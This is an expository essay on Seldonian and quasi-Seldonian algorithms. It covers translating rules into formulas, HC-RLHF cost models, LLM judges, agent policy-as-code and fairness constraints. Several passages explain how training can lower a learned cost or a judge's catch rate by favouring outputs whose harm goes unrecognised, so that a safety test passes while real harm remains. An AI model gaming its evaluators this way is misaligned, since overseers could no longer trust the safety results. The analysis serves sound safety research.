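On a larger test that used abstract placeholders instead of robot terms, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 68–69% of the time and GPT-5.5 63–67%. Accuracy fell as the formulas became more complex. These figures may understate accuracy on ordinary rules, because software generated the formulas at random and language models then paraphrased them in English. Some errors came from the paraphrases, and average accuracy rose by about ten points after people rewrote 29% of them. English and Walker (2025), in *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation*, report near-perfect translation on older benchmarks but found that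 systems struggled to connect a formula's terms to a particular setting, which fits the lower score on the robot task.

*Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) tested six models on 15 requirements from real software documents. The models translated between 63% and 83% correctly on the first attempt. Short requirements were sometimes the hardest. One allowed a manual override except under two special conditions, and the models translated it correctly only 17% of the time. A typical wrong formula made the override available when neither condition held, but did not forbid it when either did.

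Software can check that a formula is neither contradictory nor trivially true, but passing is weak evidence that it is the right formula. In Quansah and Bonnah's *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), 86% of the outputs passed such checks, but only 28% were equivalent to the reference formula. Their system builds on an older language model, so the 28% is a poor guide to current accuracy. The problem with the check remains, however, because a logic solver can return the same verdict for a faithful translation and an unfaithful one, as *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out.

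A sentence can also have more than one correct translation. If a lender asks for extra checks on "applicants under 25 or over 65 with no guarantor", the last three words may apply to both groups or only to the older one. *FOL-Proof* (2026) describes a verifier that certifies a formula if it matches at least one admissible reading of the sentence, so a certified formula may not match what the user meant.

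If a Seldonian algorithm enforces the translated formula, δ limits only the chance of violating that formula. If the translation is wrong 17% of the time and δ is 0.05, the chance of returning a model that breaks the rule the user meant could be as high as 22%, by the union bound. Asking the user to confirm the translation helps only if the user notices the errors. A precise description in plain language can make errors much easier to notice. *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (Vatsa, Hall and Eiers, 2025) reports a user study in which people reviewing changes to access policies were right 39% of the time on the hardest sub-task, and 93% of the time with a tool that described what each policy allowed.

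These accuracy figures are for translation into temporal logic, not into the Seldonian Toolkit's constraint strings. The strings have no temporal operators, so models might produce them more reliably. But if a user typed "treat women fairly", the model would still have to choose between false negative rates, approval rates and any other measure the toolkit supports.

### A cost model learned from people's labels

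*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* applies the Seldonian framework to harms that people can recognise in a language model's answers. Its method, HC-RLHF, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high predicted reward. A single reward model mixes helpfulness with safety, so training can make the language model more helpful but also more harmful.

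HC-RLHF therefore follows an earlier method, Safe RLHF, and trains two models. The reward model learns which of two answers people find more helpful, and the cost model C learns which they find more harmful. For a prompt x and answers y₁ and y₂, the cost model assumes that

Pr(people judge y₁ more harmful) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂))))

If y₁ costs 2 more than y₂, for example, the probability is 88%. The constraint function is

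g(θ) = E[C(x, y)] − τ

where the average runs over prompts from the population and the answers that model θ gives to them, and τ is the user's limit.

This limit is hard to interpret because the probabilities depend only on differences in cost. Adding 5 to every cost would fit people's labels equally well but could make an acceptable model unacceptable. Safe RLHF adds training terms that push the costs of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. HC-RLHF leaves these terms out but still treats zero as the boundary of harm in its main experiments.

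The algorithm has the usual Seldonian layout. Candidate selection trains the language model to maximise reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The average cost plus K standard deviations must stay at or below τ. In the safety test, the trained model answers the held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and Student's t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost.

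The factor K makes candidate selection cautious:

K = 4t/√B + 2t/√n

B is the number of answers in a training batch, n is the number of held-out prompts, and t is the t-test's percentile for that sample size. With B = 128, n = 4,000 and δ = 0.1, K is about 0.5, so the average cost has to be about half a standard deviation below the limit. The safety test itself adds only 0.02 standard deviations. K is larger because it also allows for noisy batches and the many versions of the model produced during training.

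Training uses a Lagrangian, so each answer loses reward in proportion to its cost. An answer loses more if its cost is far above or below the average, because a wider spread of costs raises the bound.

The paper proves that Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ if the average cost on the safety data is normally distributed. The held-out prompts are independent, so their scores are independent, unbiased estimates of the expected cost. The proof is otherwise the same as for any safety test. The normality assumption makes the algorithm quasi-Seldonian. Hoeffding's inequality could replace the t-test only if the costs had a known range. The theorem also assumes that future prompts resemble past ones, an assumption that fails if people learn to rephrase requests the model refuses.

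As printed, the algorithm compares the bound on the average cost with zero instead of τ, so it enforces the stated constraint only when τ is zero. With τ = −4, it could return a model whose average cost is −1.

The experiments used three small models: Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B. The researchers first trained them to follow instructions, then used a public data set with separate labels for helpfulness and harm. To test the guarantee, they ran HC-RLHF 30 times on the smallest model, with 1,000 training examples per run, τ = 0 and δ = 0.1. Every candidate passed the safety test, and none exceeded the limit on a large held-out set. With no failures in 30 runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows.

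A second experiment trained Llama with 72,000 examples and five limits from 0 down to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. Each result comes from a single run.

### From learned cost to real harm

Both experiments measured harm with the same cost model that guided the training. To see what this leaves open, let H(x, y) be the real harm of an answer, measured on the same scale as the cost. Then

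E[H] = E[C] + E[H − C]

The safety test bounds the first term. The second term is the cost model's average error on the new model's answers, and using more held-out prompts does not reduce it. If the cost model underestimates harm by 3 on average, a model that passes at τ = 0 could have an average harm of 3.

Training can make this error larger, because it can lower the learned cost either by making answers less harmful or by favouring answers whose harm the cost model underestimates. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* describes this problem for reward models, where the predicted reward keeps rising while the real quality of the answers falls. The same could happen with cost, and the safety test would not detect it because the test relies on the same scores.

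The researchers also had another language model, gpt-4o-mini, compare answers to 100 new prompts. It rated the answers from Llama trained with HC-RLHF more harmless than those from Llama trained with Safe RLHF in 46 cases and less harmless in 29, with 25 ties. This is some evidence that the gains are real, though a lead of that size among the 75 decided comparisons would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The comparison also only ranks the two methods and doesn't measure how often either produces harm.

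Even a perfect cost model would limit only the average harm. A user who wants to limit the share of harmful answers needs a yes-or-no judgement of whether each one is harmful.

### What a judge's flags prove

Suppose a judge flags outputs as harmful. The judge could be a cost model with a cut-off or a language model with instructions. Let h be the true share of harmful outputs, c the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. Then

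flagged share = c·h + f·(1 − h)

The flagged share includes every harmful output the judge catches, so the harmful share h is at most the flagged share divided by the catch rate c. If a safety test shows that the judge flags at most 1% of outputs, and the judge catches 90% of harmful ones, true harm is at most about 1.1%. If training has lowered the catch rate to 10%, the same test result only limits true harm to 10%.

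Training can lower the catch rate by removing the outputs that the judge recognises. Suppose an old model gives 10,000 answers, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the judge catches 900 of these. Training replaces those 900 with harmless answers and leaves the other 100 alone. Leaving false alarms aside, the judge now flags nothing, although 1% of the answers are harmful. Its catch rate has dropped from 90% to zero. A user who relied on the old catch rate would conclude that the new model gives no harmful answers, so the catch rate must be measured on the new model's outputs.

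A judge's accuracy can also vary with the model it is judging, even without any such training. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured this for judges that marked exam answers as correct or incorrect. He summarised a judge's quality as J = c − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the same judge had a J of 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's.

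If the error rates are known, the user can correct for them:

h = (flagged share − f)/(c − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a correction of this kind, with confidence intervals that allow for uncertainty in the error rates. But in Fiedler's biology test, applying one set of error rates to both models made the comparison worse. The corrected figures put one model 22 percentage points behind the other, when it was actually 4.8 points more accurate. The test measured correct answers, but the same arithmetic applies to judgements of harm.

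Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the correction into a safety test. People label a small sample of outputs, which gives estimates of c and f, and the judge labels a much larger one. To certify that harm is below a limit α, the test requires

flagged share < f + (c − f)·α − margin

The margin covers the sampling error in both samples. Suppose α is 2% and the estimates are c = 90% and f = 1%. People have labelled 1,000 outputs and the judge has labelled 10,000. For 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.6 percentage points, so the judge may flag at most about 2.2% of outputs, which corresponds to a true harm rate of 1.3%.

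A user could certify the model at about the same harm rate with the 1,000 human labels alone, so the judge's 10,000 labels add almost nothing. If the judge's catch rate c and false-flag rate f were known exactly, the user could certify a model with a true harm rate of up to about 1.7%. Most of the margin comes from uncertainty about f, because nearly all the outputs are harmless and even a small error in f changes the expected number of flags. The catch rate is also uncertain, since a sample of 1,000 outputs with 2% harm contains only about 20 harmful ones. A judge therefore saves more human labour when harm is common than when a user wants to certify that it is rare.

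### Rules written as text

In the comparison of HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, gpt-4o-mini scored each answer from 1 to 10 using a written list of 14 kinds of harm, from animal abuse to incitement to violence. This is the simplest use of written rules. The user can write or change such a list in minutes, but the judge determines what each item means. For example, one item is whether an answer handles controversial politics neutrally. Two judges could reasonably disagree about that, in which case the same list would produce two different constraint functions.

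AI companies also use written rules in training. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares pairs of answers against a list of principles, and its choices replace human labels for harmlessness. OpenAI's deliberative alignment teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about the policy before answering. Neither method gives a confidence bound on how often the trained model breaks the rules. Getting one would require a separate test of the model's outputs, using a judge or human labels.

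Another approach, used in *interwhen* (2026), is to turn the rules into code. The paper reports that it is hard to check reliably whether a model's unfinished work complies with a plain-language policy, even when the rules leave no room for judgement. Instead, a language model writes a formal specification of the policy, then a program that checks compliance, with a proof that the program matches the specification. The proof doesn't show that the specification matches the policy.

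Amazon already sells a service that translates written policies into formal logic, and *VERAFI* (2025) cites it as a practical use of the technique. VERAFI, a system for financial tasks, puts the translated rules into the model's instructions as guidance instead of checking the finished answer against them, so translating the rules does not guarantee that the answer follows them.

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, enforce the translated rules while an AI agent works. They started from a policy of 88 rules for agents that handle medical records, which earlier researchers had written with the help of a language model. Those researchers had coded 23 of the rules by hand. In the new system, one language model writes the code, a parser looks for errors and contradictions, and another language model judges whether the code matches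 the policy. A separate program then blocks any action that the code forbids. A prompt can't make this program ignore a rule, because it doesn't use a language model.

The guarantee covers the code and the actions that the program can see. The program cannot block harmful advice that the agent gives in conversation, and it has only limited support for rules about the order of actions. Mondl and colleagues, who work for Sondera, a company that develops such controls, measured how much their rules blocked but not whether the agent could still do its job. Their full rule set included some rules from the earlier system's code. In one set of ordinary tasks, it blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record, one fewer than a single rule against all changes would have blocked.

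### Reach and reliability

The argument for judges and learned costs is that they cover harms no formula can define. Insults, hints that encourage self-harm and biased tone take too many forms to list, and people recognise many of them without being able to define them. Without a judge or learned cost, such harms usually go unconstrained. The HC-RLHF results suggest that even an imperfect cost model can reduce harm during training.

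The objection is that a fallible model then determines what the constraint means. Formulas can also depend on imperfect data, as the lender's false negative rate depends on its records of who repaid, but those records exist before training starts, and training cannot change who repaid. A judge model has to assess new outputs, and training favours the ones it rates as acceptable. A user can also read a formula to see what it measures, which is not possible with a cost model's millions of parameters.

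This objection is strongest when the same judge guides training and certifies the result. A designer can separate the two jobs by using the learned cost model only in candidate selection and having people label the outputs in the safety test. The guarantee then covers harm as those people judge it, even if the cost model is wrong.

Human labels make this expensive. Certifying a failure rate below 1% takes at least 299 trials, as with the delivery robot, but here people have to judge every one. A lender can test every new model on the same kind of repayment records, but each new language model gives new answers that people have to label.

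## Whether the enforced formula matches what the user meant

A typed formula avoids the errors of a fallible judge, but the formula can be wrong. A lender that wants to treat creditworthy women and men alike might mistype its rule, type it correctly but later find that it measures the wrong thing, or choose a rule that suits the applicants in its records but fails for next year's applicants. A Seldonian algorithm's guarantee can still hold in all three cases, because δ limits only the chance that g(θ) is above zero in the population that supplied the data.

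Program verification has the same weakness. As Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) point out in *claimcheck*, proving that a program meets its specification does not show that the specification captures what its author meant.

### Mistyped formulas

The supplement to the RobinHood paper lists example constraints for common fairness definitions, and one of them contains a misprint. Equalised odds requires two rates to match across groups: the false positive rate (FPR), which is the share of uncreditworthy people whom the model approves, and the true positive rate (TPR), the share of creditworthy people whom it approves. With a tolerance ε, the constraint should be

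g = |FPR(women) − FPR(men)| + |TPR(women) − TPR(men)| − ε

The supplement prints

g = |FPR(women) − TPR(men)| + |FPR(men) − TPR(women)| − ε

This compares each group's false positives with the other group's true positives. Two invented models show the effect.

| Model | Women: FPR, TPR | Men: FPR, TPR | Correct g | Printed g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.8 | −ε | 1.4 − ε |
| B | 0.2, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.8 − ε | −ε |

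The printed formula rejects Model A at any sensible tolerance, even though its error rates are identical for women and men. It accepts Model B, which approves 60% of creditworthy women but only 20% of creditworthy men.

The printed formula also rules out almost every useful model. A model can meet the requirement that the formula be at or below zero only if TPR − FPR for women plus TPR − FPR for men is at most ε. This difference measures how well the model separates good applicants from bad ones. If ε = 0.1, the two groups are the same size, and half of each group is creditworthy, a model that passes can be at most 52.5% accurate. A lender would probably notice such low accuracy and recheck the formula.

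Other mistakes are harder to notice. The same supplement defines the false positive rate as wrong approvals divided by the number of creditworthy people, when the denominator should be the number of people who are not creditworthy. Suppose 900 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men are creditworthy, and the model wrongly approves 20 women and 100 men. The true false positive rate is 20% for both groups, but the supplement's definition gives 2.2% for women and 20% for men. The supplement also explains treatment equality backwards, saying that a higher ratio of false negatives to false positives among women means fewer wrongly refused women or more wrongly approved ones.

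A misprint in a supplement need not affect the software, but a user who copied the formula would get a valid guarantee on the wrong rule. One NeurIPS reviewer had asked whether RobinHood would extend easily to equalised odds "provided an appropriate g is given". Judging by the supplement, even the interface's developers can specify g incorrectly.

Users could catch many such errors by testing a formula on invented models that they already know should pass or fail, as in the table. The test requires only arithmetic on made-up rates, so it needs no data and uses up none of δ.

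*Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic (LTL) and found that translating English into formulas was the most common source of errors. Even researchers in formal methods and robotics made errors similar to those of learners. The toolkit's constraint strings are simpler than LTL, so error rates for them may well be lower.

### The wrong quantity

The NeurIPS reviewer who disliked RobinHood's use of the word "fair" argued that fairness also depends on where a model is used and how it was built. The reviewer also questioned constraints on the expected rewards of women and men, because those rewards may reflect structural problems.

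Thomas and colleagues do not claim to ensure that the enforced formula matches what the user meant. Their framework leaves the definition of unacceptable behaviour to the user and is not meant to give machines a sense of morality. They say the definition in their own hiring example does not capture every type of discrimination.

That definition compares average prediction errors. It is designed to allow higher predictions for one group, since that group may really have higher aptitude. In the hiring example, a perfect predictor would give group A an average of 1 and group B an average of −1, yet its discrimination score would be zero. An employer who wanted both groups to have the same chance of an interview would need a different g.

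Average errors can also cancel within a group. Thomas and colleagues applied the definition to records of 43,303 Brazilian university students, predicting their grade point averages from entrance exams. Standard methods tended to overrate men and underrate women, and the Seldonian versions limited the gap in average error to 0.05 with about 95% probability. A model could still meet that limit while underrating half of the women, possibly the strongest applicants, by half a grade point and overrating the other half by the same amount.

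Leaving the definition to the user seems reasonable, since a designer can't know what matters in every field, but the value of the guarantee then depends on how well the user chooses it.

### How well people choose

In *I think this is fair*, Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025) asked 26 people without AI expertise to set fairness rules for a credit-rating model. The study used the same German credit records as the toolkit's tutorial. Participants chose which features to protect, matched them with fairness metrics and set thresholds, thinking aloud as they worked.

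They wanted to protect many features that the law does not, and they tailored their metrics to the context. Some preferred to design their own definition. Their thresholds varied but were stricter than those experts typically use, such as a difference of up to ten percentage points between groups.

These results favour flexible interfaces, because a short menu would have excluded some of what people asked for. They also suggest that users will often get NSF, because stricter thresholds require much more data.

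People's preferences are a good guide only if they understand the options. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, note that earlier tools for non-experts assumed that users did, without testing it. They built a dashboard that shows four fairness metrics for a system that matches job seekers with vacancies, and tested it with 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers, using synthetic data with known biases built in.

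Most participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group. But the median score on a test of understanding was only 39.6% after a tutorial of about nine minutes, and 43.2% after participants used the dashboard. How well participants thought they understood correlated with their earlier familiarity with the subject, not with their scores. The human resources employees did no better than the job seekers.

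The scores are a rough guide to how well people understood any one metric, because most of the marks concerned the dashboard's combined fairness score and only 16% were for questions directly about metric definitions. Still, the participants had an easier task than someone writing a constraint. They could see each group's results on the dashboard, whereas a user of a Seldonian algorithm has to pick the metric, the groups and the tolerance before seeing any model. If people misjudge their own understanding, asking them to confirm that a formula matches what they meant is a weak check.

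### Rules that cannot all hold

Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022) warn in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* that some definitions cannot be enforced together, citing 2017 papers by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, among others. A user who is unsure which definition is right therefore may not be able to impose several at once.

Of the same 1,000 women and 1,000 men, 900 women and 500 men are creditworthy. Suppose the model refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants and approves 20% of uncreditworthy ones in both groups, so it satisfies equalised odds exactly.

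| | Good applicants approved | Bad applicants approved | Default rate among approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 810 | 20 | 2.4% |
| Men | 450 | 100 | 18.2% |

An approved man is more than seven times as likely to default as an approved woman. If the lender also wants approved men and women to default at the same rate, it has to give something up. To lower the default rate among approved men to 2.4% while still approving 450 creditworthy men, the model could approve only about 11 men who would default, which would cut the men's false positive rate from 20% to 2.2%.

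The conflict does not come from a poor choice of model. In each group, with p the share of creditworthy applicants,

bad approvals / good approvals = (FPR / TPR) × (1 − p) / p

If both groups have the same FPR and TPR, the left-hand side can be equal for both only if p is also the same or the model never approves a bad applicant. Chouldechova's paper applies similar reasoning to predictions of reoffending, where it explains much of the COMPAS dispute. Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for risk scores. Unless the groups have the same underlying rate or prediction is perfect, a score cannot both correspond to the same probability in each group and have the same average in each group among people with the same outcome.

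If the rules allow some slack, whether they conflict depends on how accurate a model can be. Suppose the lender allows a gap of three percentage points between the two groups in false negative rates, false positive rates and default rates. A model that refuses 10% of creditworthy applicants in each group and has the same false positive rate in both meets all three limits only if that rate is below about 3%. Whether such a model exists depends on how well the application data predict repayment, which the lender can't work out from the formulas.

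### An NSF without a reason

If the lender imposes these three rules and gets NSF, it can't tell from that result whether more held-out data would have helped. The candidate might have had a false positive rate of 20% in both groups and a default gap of nearly 16 points, in which case no amount of data would have helped. Or it might have had false positive rates of 2% and a default gap of about two points, in which case a larger sample would have been enough.

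In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) explain that an algorithm may return "No Solution Found" (NSF) because the constraints are impossible to satisfy together or because there is too little data. A failed search or a mistyped formula can also produce an NSF. The user's best response depends on the cause.

Another NeurIPS reviewer asked whether RobinHood could recognise when no acceptable policy exists. The reviewer also asked why it ever returns NSF for a rule such as equal opportunity, since a policy that decides at random treats both groups alike. When that is the only rule, an acceptable model exists, so an NSF must come from too little data or a poor search. This reasoning doesn't apply to the three rules above, because random approval gives default rates of 10% for women and 50% for men.

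The algorithm could give a partial answer from the candidate-selection data. If the best model it found breaks a limit even before the software adds a margin for sampling error, more data for the safety test is unlikely to help. But this would not show whether the rules conflict or the search missed a good model.

### Harm that appears years later

A rule about approval rates or error rates looks only at the decision. The lender may care more about what happens to applicants afterwards, such as how much they are saving two years later. Weber and colleagues call this the delayed impact of a model, and their algorithm, ELF, lets the user constrain it directly:

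g(θ) = τ − E[I | group]

Here I is the recorded impact, where higher is better, and τ is the lowest acceptable average. To keep a disadvantaged group from becoming worse off, the user can set τ to the group's average under the current model.

The data record only the impact of the old model's decisions, so ELF uses importance sampling. Seldonian reinforcement learning does too, but ELF has only one decision to reweight for each applicant.

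Besides the usual assumptions behind its confidence interval, the guarantee needs three more conditions:

- The model's prediction depends only on the applicant's features.
- For a given applicant and decision, the impact has the same distribution whichever model made the decision.
- The old model had some chance of making any decision that the new one might make.

The second condition could fail if a new model approved far more mortgages in one town, because house prices might rise and the same loan would then do less for a borrower's savings. The third condition fails for a lender that approves everyone above a fixed cut-off and no one below it, because its records contain nothing about how people below the cut-off would have fared with a loan.

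ELF also assumes that the world has not changed since the data were collected. Weber and colleagues admit that this assumption is awkward here, because long-term impacts take a long time to measure. A lender that wants to constrain savings two years after a decision must use data on decisions that are at least two years old.

The experiments with ELF used records of young people leaving foster care in the United States. The task was to predict who would have a full-time job, and the constraints required that the average impact on Black people and on White people each be no worse than under an existing classifier, with δ = 0.1 for each group. In the main experiment, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint across 500 trials. It returned no models when given fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 records it returned one 91% of the time.

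The comparison methods included a quasi-Seldonian algorithm that enforced ordinary fairness definitions such as equal opportunity. Every comparison method always violated the constraint for Black people, and often or always violated the constraint for White people. A user could therefore have received a valid guarantee of equal opportunity and still have had a model that left people worse off.

However, the impact in this experiment was synthetic, computed as 0.9 times the prediction (1 if positive) plus 0.1 times random noise. The noise has the same average under every model, so the constraint only requires each group to receive positive predictions at least as often as before. A user who knew this could have typed it into the toolkit as a limit on positive rates. The other methods failed because nobody had given them that rule to enforce. Recorded impacts would be useful in real lending,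 where nobody knows the formula that links a decision to later savings.

When the researchers reduced the influence of predictions on impact, ELF needed more data before it returned a model. If a decision has almost no effect on someone's savings, it is hard to show that the new model does no harm.

### A different population

Even if the formula is right, a model that satisfies it can stop doing so when the mix of applicants changes. Suppose the lender requires that the model refuse at most 10% of creditworthy women. In its records, 80% of these women are over 30, and the model refuses 5% of the women over 30 and 20% of the younger women. The overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%, so the model meets the requirement. If an advertising campaign then raises the share of younger women to half, the rate rises to 12.5%, although the model treats every applicant as before.

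Giguere and colleagues address this with a family of algorithms called Shifty. The user names the attribute whose proportions may change, here age, and gives the new proportions. The software weights each record in the safety test by the new share of its age group divided by the old share. Younger women get a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and older women get 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted refusal rate is 12.5%, which matches the future rate even though the lender has no future data.

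A user who doesn't know the new proportions can give a range for each. Shifty searches those ranges for the proportions that give the highest upper bound on g, and returns the model only if that bound is at or below zero. In the example, the rule holds as long as younger women make up at most a third of creditworthy women, so Shifty would return NSF for a range of 20–40%. A cautious user who gives a wide range may therefore get no model.

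The guarantee requires that only the proportions of the age groups change. Within each age group, the share of women and the distribution of features and repayment outcomes must stay the same. The true proportions must also fall within the user's range. The version that Giguere and colleagues tested is quasi-Seldonian because it relies on Student's t-test.

In the reported experiments, models from earlier algorithms sometimes broke their fairness constraints after a shift, while Shifty's did not, and Shifty rarely returned "No Solution Found" (NSF). The researchers created the shifts by resampling US census records and the Brazilian student data in proportions that satisfied Shifty's assumptions. This is a fair test of the algorithm, but it doesn't show how often real populations change in ways that satisfy those assumptions.

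Some formulas are more sensitive to the mix of groups than others. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, give the example of a model with a positive rate of 80% in one group and 40% in another. As the second group grows from 0% to 100% of the population, the overall rate falls from 80% to 40%. The overall rate stays constant only if the two groups have equal rates. Their training method uses this fact to keep the overall rate stable across a range of proportions, so the user doesn't need to know the new proportions in advance.

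The gap between the two groups remains 40 points. A rule that compares women directly with men will therefore still hold if more women apply, provided they resemble the women who applied before. The edited disparate-impact rule from the German credit tutorial can fail in that case because it compares one group with everyone. With positive rates of 50% for men and 41% for women, the model met a minimum ratio of 0.9 when the groups were equal in size, but it would break the rule once women made up more than about 56% of applicants.

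Neither method covers changes within a group. In a recession, borrowers of every age may become less likely to repay. The model's error rates could then change even though the proportion of borrowers in each age group stays the same, and reweighting the old records would not reveal the change.

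## Must a more flexible interface give weaker algorithms?

Every constraint that an interface admits is one more that the designer has to estimate, search for and prove something about. It is tempting to conclude that an algorithm that accepts many constraints must be worse than one that accepts few. The argument goes like this:

1. An algorithm must honour every constraint its interface admits.
2. If one class of constraints contains another, the worst case over the larger class is at least as hard.
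3. Users meet that worst-case difficulty in ordinary use.

Flexibility would then have to weaken either the algorithm's performance or its guarantee. The claim about larger classes is true by simple logic, but there are good replies to the rest of the argument.

### The same argument about logic

Levesque and Brachman (1985) argued in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that the more a language can express, the harder it can be for a program to store facts as sentences in that language and correctly work out what follows from them. First-order logic, which has "and", "or", "not", "every" and "some", is so expressive that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one sentence follows from others. At the other extreme, a database table can record that a course belongs to the mathematics department, but not that it belongs to either mathematics or history.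 A program can therefore answer questions about the table by looking things up and counting.

One of their examples is a pair of small languages for describing kinds of people. A program must decide whether everyone who fits one description also fits another. In the smaller language, a user can write "every friend is a doctor" or "has a child" and join such phrases with "and". The program can compare two descriptions part by part, in time that grows with the square of their length.

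The larger language adds one operator, which narrows a relation, as in "every friend *who has a child* is happy". This makes the task co-NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for it would also solve problems that researchers believe have no fast solution. Suppose that all of Ann's friends who have a child are happy, and so are all her friends whose children are all doctors. Then every friend of Ann's must be happy, because the first rule covers friends with children and the second covers childless friends, who have no child who isn't a doctor. Neither language contains "or", but the program now has to reason by cases, and the number of cases can double with each new condition.

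Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, call the computational difficulty of reasoning "perilously sensitive" to small changes in the language. Even specialists could misjudge this difficulty. Bernhard Nebel proved in 1988 that reasoning was intractable in KANDOR, a system conjectured to have a fast and complete algorithm.

Constraint languages can be just as sensitive to small changes in what users may write. Allowing "or" in limits on approval rates is enough to make finding a model NP-hard, and a temporal rule with no time limit can be impossible to learn from any fixed amount of data.

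Levesque and Brachman thought that no single language was best and that each was a different point on the trade-off. They did not conclude that designers should always choose the smallest language. Doyle and Patil later objected that languages restricted for speed were too weak for general use.

### A larger class and a single user's rule

The claim about larger classes is easy to prove. Any algorithm that handles the larger class also handles the smaller one, and its worst case over the smaller class can't be worse than over the larger. The best algorithm for the smaller class therefore does at least as well in the worst case as the best algorithm for the larger one.

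However, a more flexible interface need not make the worst case harder. For example, letting users write the max of two rules adds nothing to the search, because satisfying the max only requires satisfying both rules.

The proof also compares only the hardest constraints in each class, whereas a user cares about one particular rule. A narrow interface can make that user worse off by forcing them to use a stricter rule than they wanted. For example, the model that refuses 18% of creditworthy men and 15% of creditworthy women satisfies the lender's original one-sided rule, which has a three-point tolerance, with six points to spare. With Hoeffding's inequality and δ = 0.05, about 2,050 people per group would be enough to show this, if the sample rates match the true ones.

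With the five-button menu, the lender would have to choose the two-sided rule, equal opportunity. At the same tolerance, the model is exactly at the limit, so it could pass a valid safety test at most about 5% of the time, however much data the lender collected. In this case the more flexible interface needs far less data for the same guarantee.

### Returning nothing

If "honouring" a constraint means always returning a model that satisfies it, no algorithm can do that for every formula, because users can write constraints that no model satisfies.

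Users who are free to choose their own constraints can easily choose ones that no model can satisfy together, as the synthetic hiring example shows. Average aptitude is 1 in group A and −1 in group B. Since a prediction equals true aptitude plus an error, the gap between the groups' average predictions is 2 plus the gap between their average errors. If the gap in errors is at most 0.1 in either direction, the gap in predictions is at least 1.9, so no model can keep both gaps below 0.1. Thomas and colleagues point out that a Seldonian algorithm should return No Solution Found (NSF) here with high probability. UMass describes NSF as a consequence of giving users this freedom.

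A behavioural constraint is easier to satisfy because the algorithm can satisfy it by returning "No Solution Found" (NSF). If a constraint is too hard, the user may not get a useful model, but safety is not reduced.

Levesque and Brachman considered a similar option for reasoning programs, which could stop after a time limit and answer "unknown". They thought this much less serious than answering "yes" when the truth is "no", but called it a pseudo-solution because it would be very hard to specify what answers the program would give. Part of this objection applies to NSF, because a user knows that the algorithm will return an unacceptable model with probability at most δ, but not how likely it is to return any model.

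Hard constraints can also weaken the guarantee indirectly, if a designer responds to frequent NSFs by adopting a less reliable bound. This is tempting because such a bound can require much less data. Thomas and colleagues ran two regression algorithms on the hiring example 200 times for each amount of data, with a tolerance of 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The algorithm that used Hoeffding's inequality needed about 300,000 applicants to return a model in more than half of the trials. The one that used Student's t-test needed about 10,000, and it still broke the limit in fewer than 5% of trials.

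But both algorithms were built for the same single constraint, a limit on the gap in average errors, so this thirtyfold difference has nothing to do with flexibility. Even an algorithm with the narrowest interface can need a lot of data if its designer insists on a guarantee without approximations.

### Sending easy formulas to special methods

Whether the worst case matters depends on what the software is for. Levesque and Brachman contrast a mathematician, who might let a program work on an open problem for months, with a robot that must find out whether it is raining before it can act. They argue that a robot's reasoning service has to be dependable, and that good average performance isn't enough when nobody can say what an average question is.

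A lender is usually closer to the mathematician, because it can leave a search running overnight and keep its old procedure if the result is No Solution Found (NSF). Many of the rules it is likely to write are also simpler than the worst case. None of the five definitions on the toolkit's menu contains an "or". Disparate impact uses min, but only to require that both ratios reach 0.8.

A flexible system could therefore recognise easy formulas and send them to faster methods:

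1. Parse the user's constraints.
2. If they are all linear limits on rates, joined by "and", use the reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues. (The groups over which the rates are measured must not depend on the model.) An absolute gap counts as two linear limits.
3. If they include ratios such as the default rate among approved applicants, use the grid method of Celis and colleagues.
4. Otherwise, use black-box search.
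5. Run the same safety test on the candidate, whichever method found it.

Someone who types a simple rule would then get much the same search as in a system that accepts only simple rules. Levesque and Brachman describe an early precedent, KRYPTON, which had a general theorem prover and a separate, much faster component for comparing descriptions, although the theorem prover could have done both jobs.

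Some specialised methods already provide a suitable guarantee. Thomas and colleagues count data-driven robust optimisation among Seldonian algorithms and describe it as particularly efficient, but it requires convex constraints and an objective of a particular form, so it can't be used for the applications in their paper. A designer could use it when those conditions hold and a general method otherwise.

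The designer has to build and check every route, but the amount of checking depends on what varies between them. If only the search differs, one proof of the safety test covers every route. Sending a formula to the wrong search method could then waste time or produce an unnecessary NSF, but it couldn't make the guarantee false.

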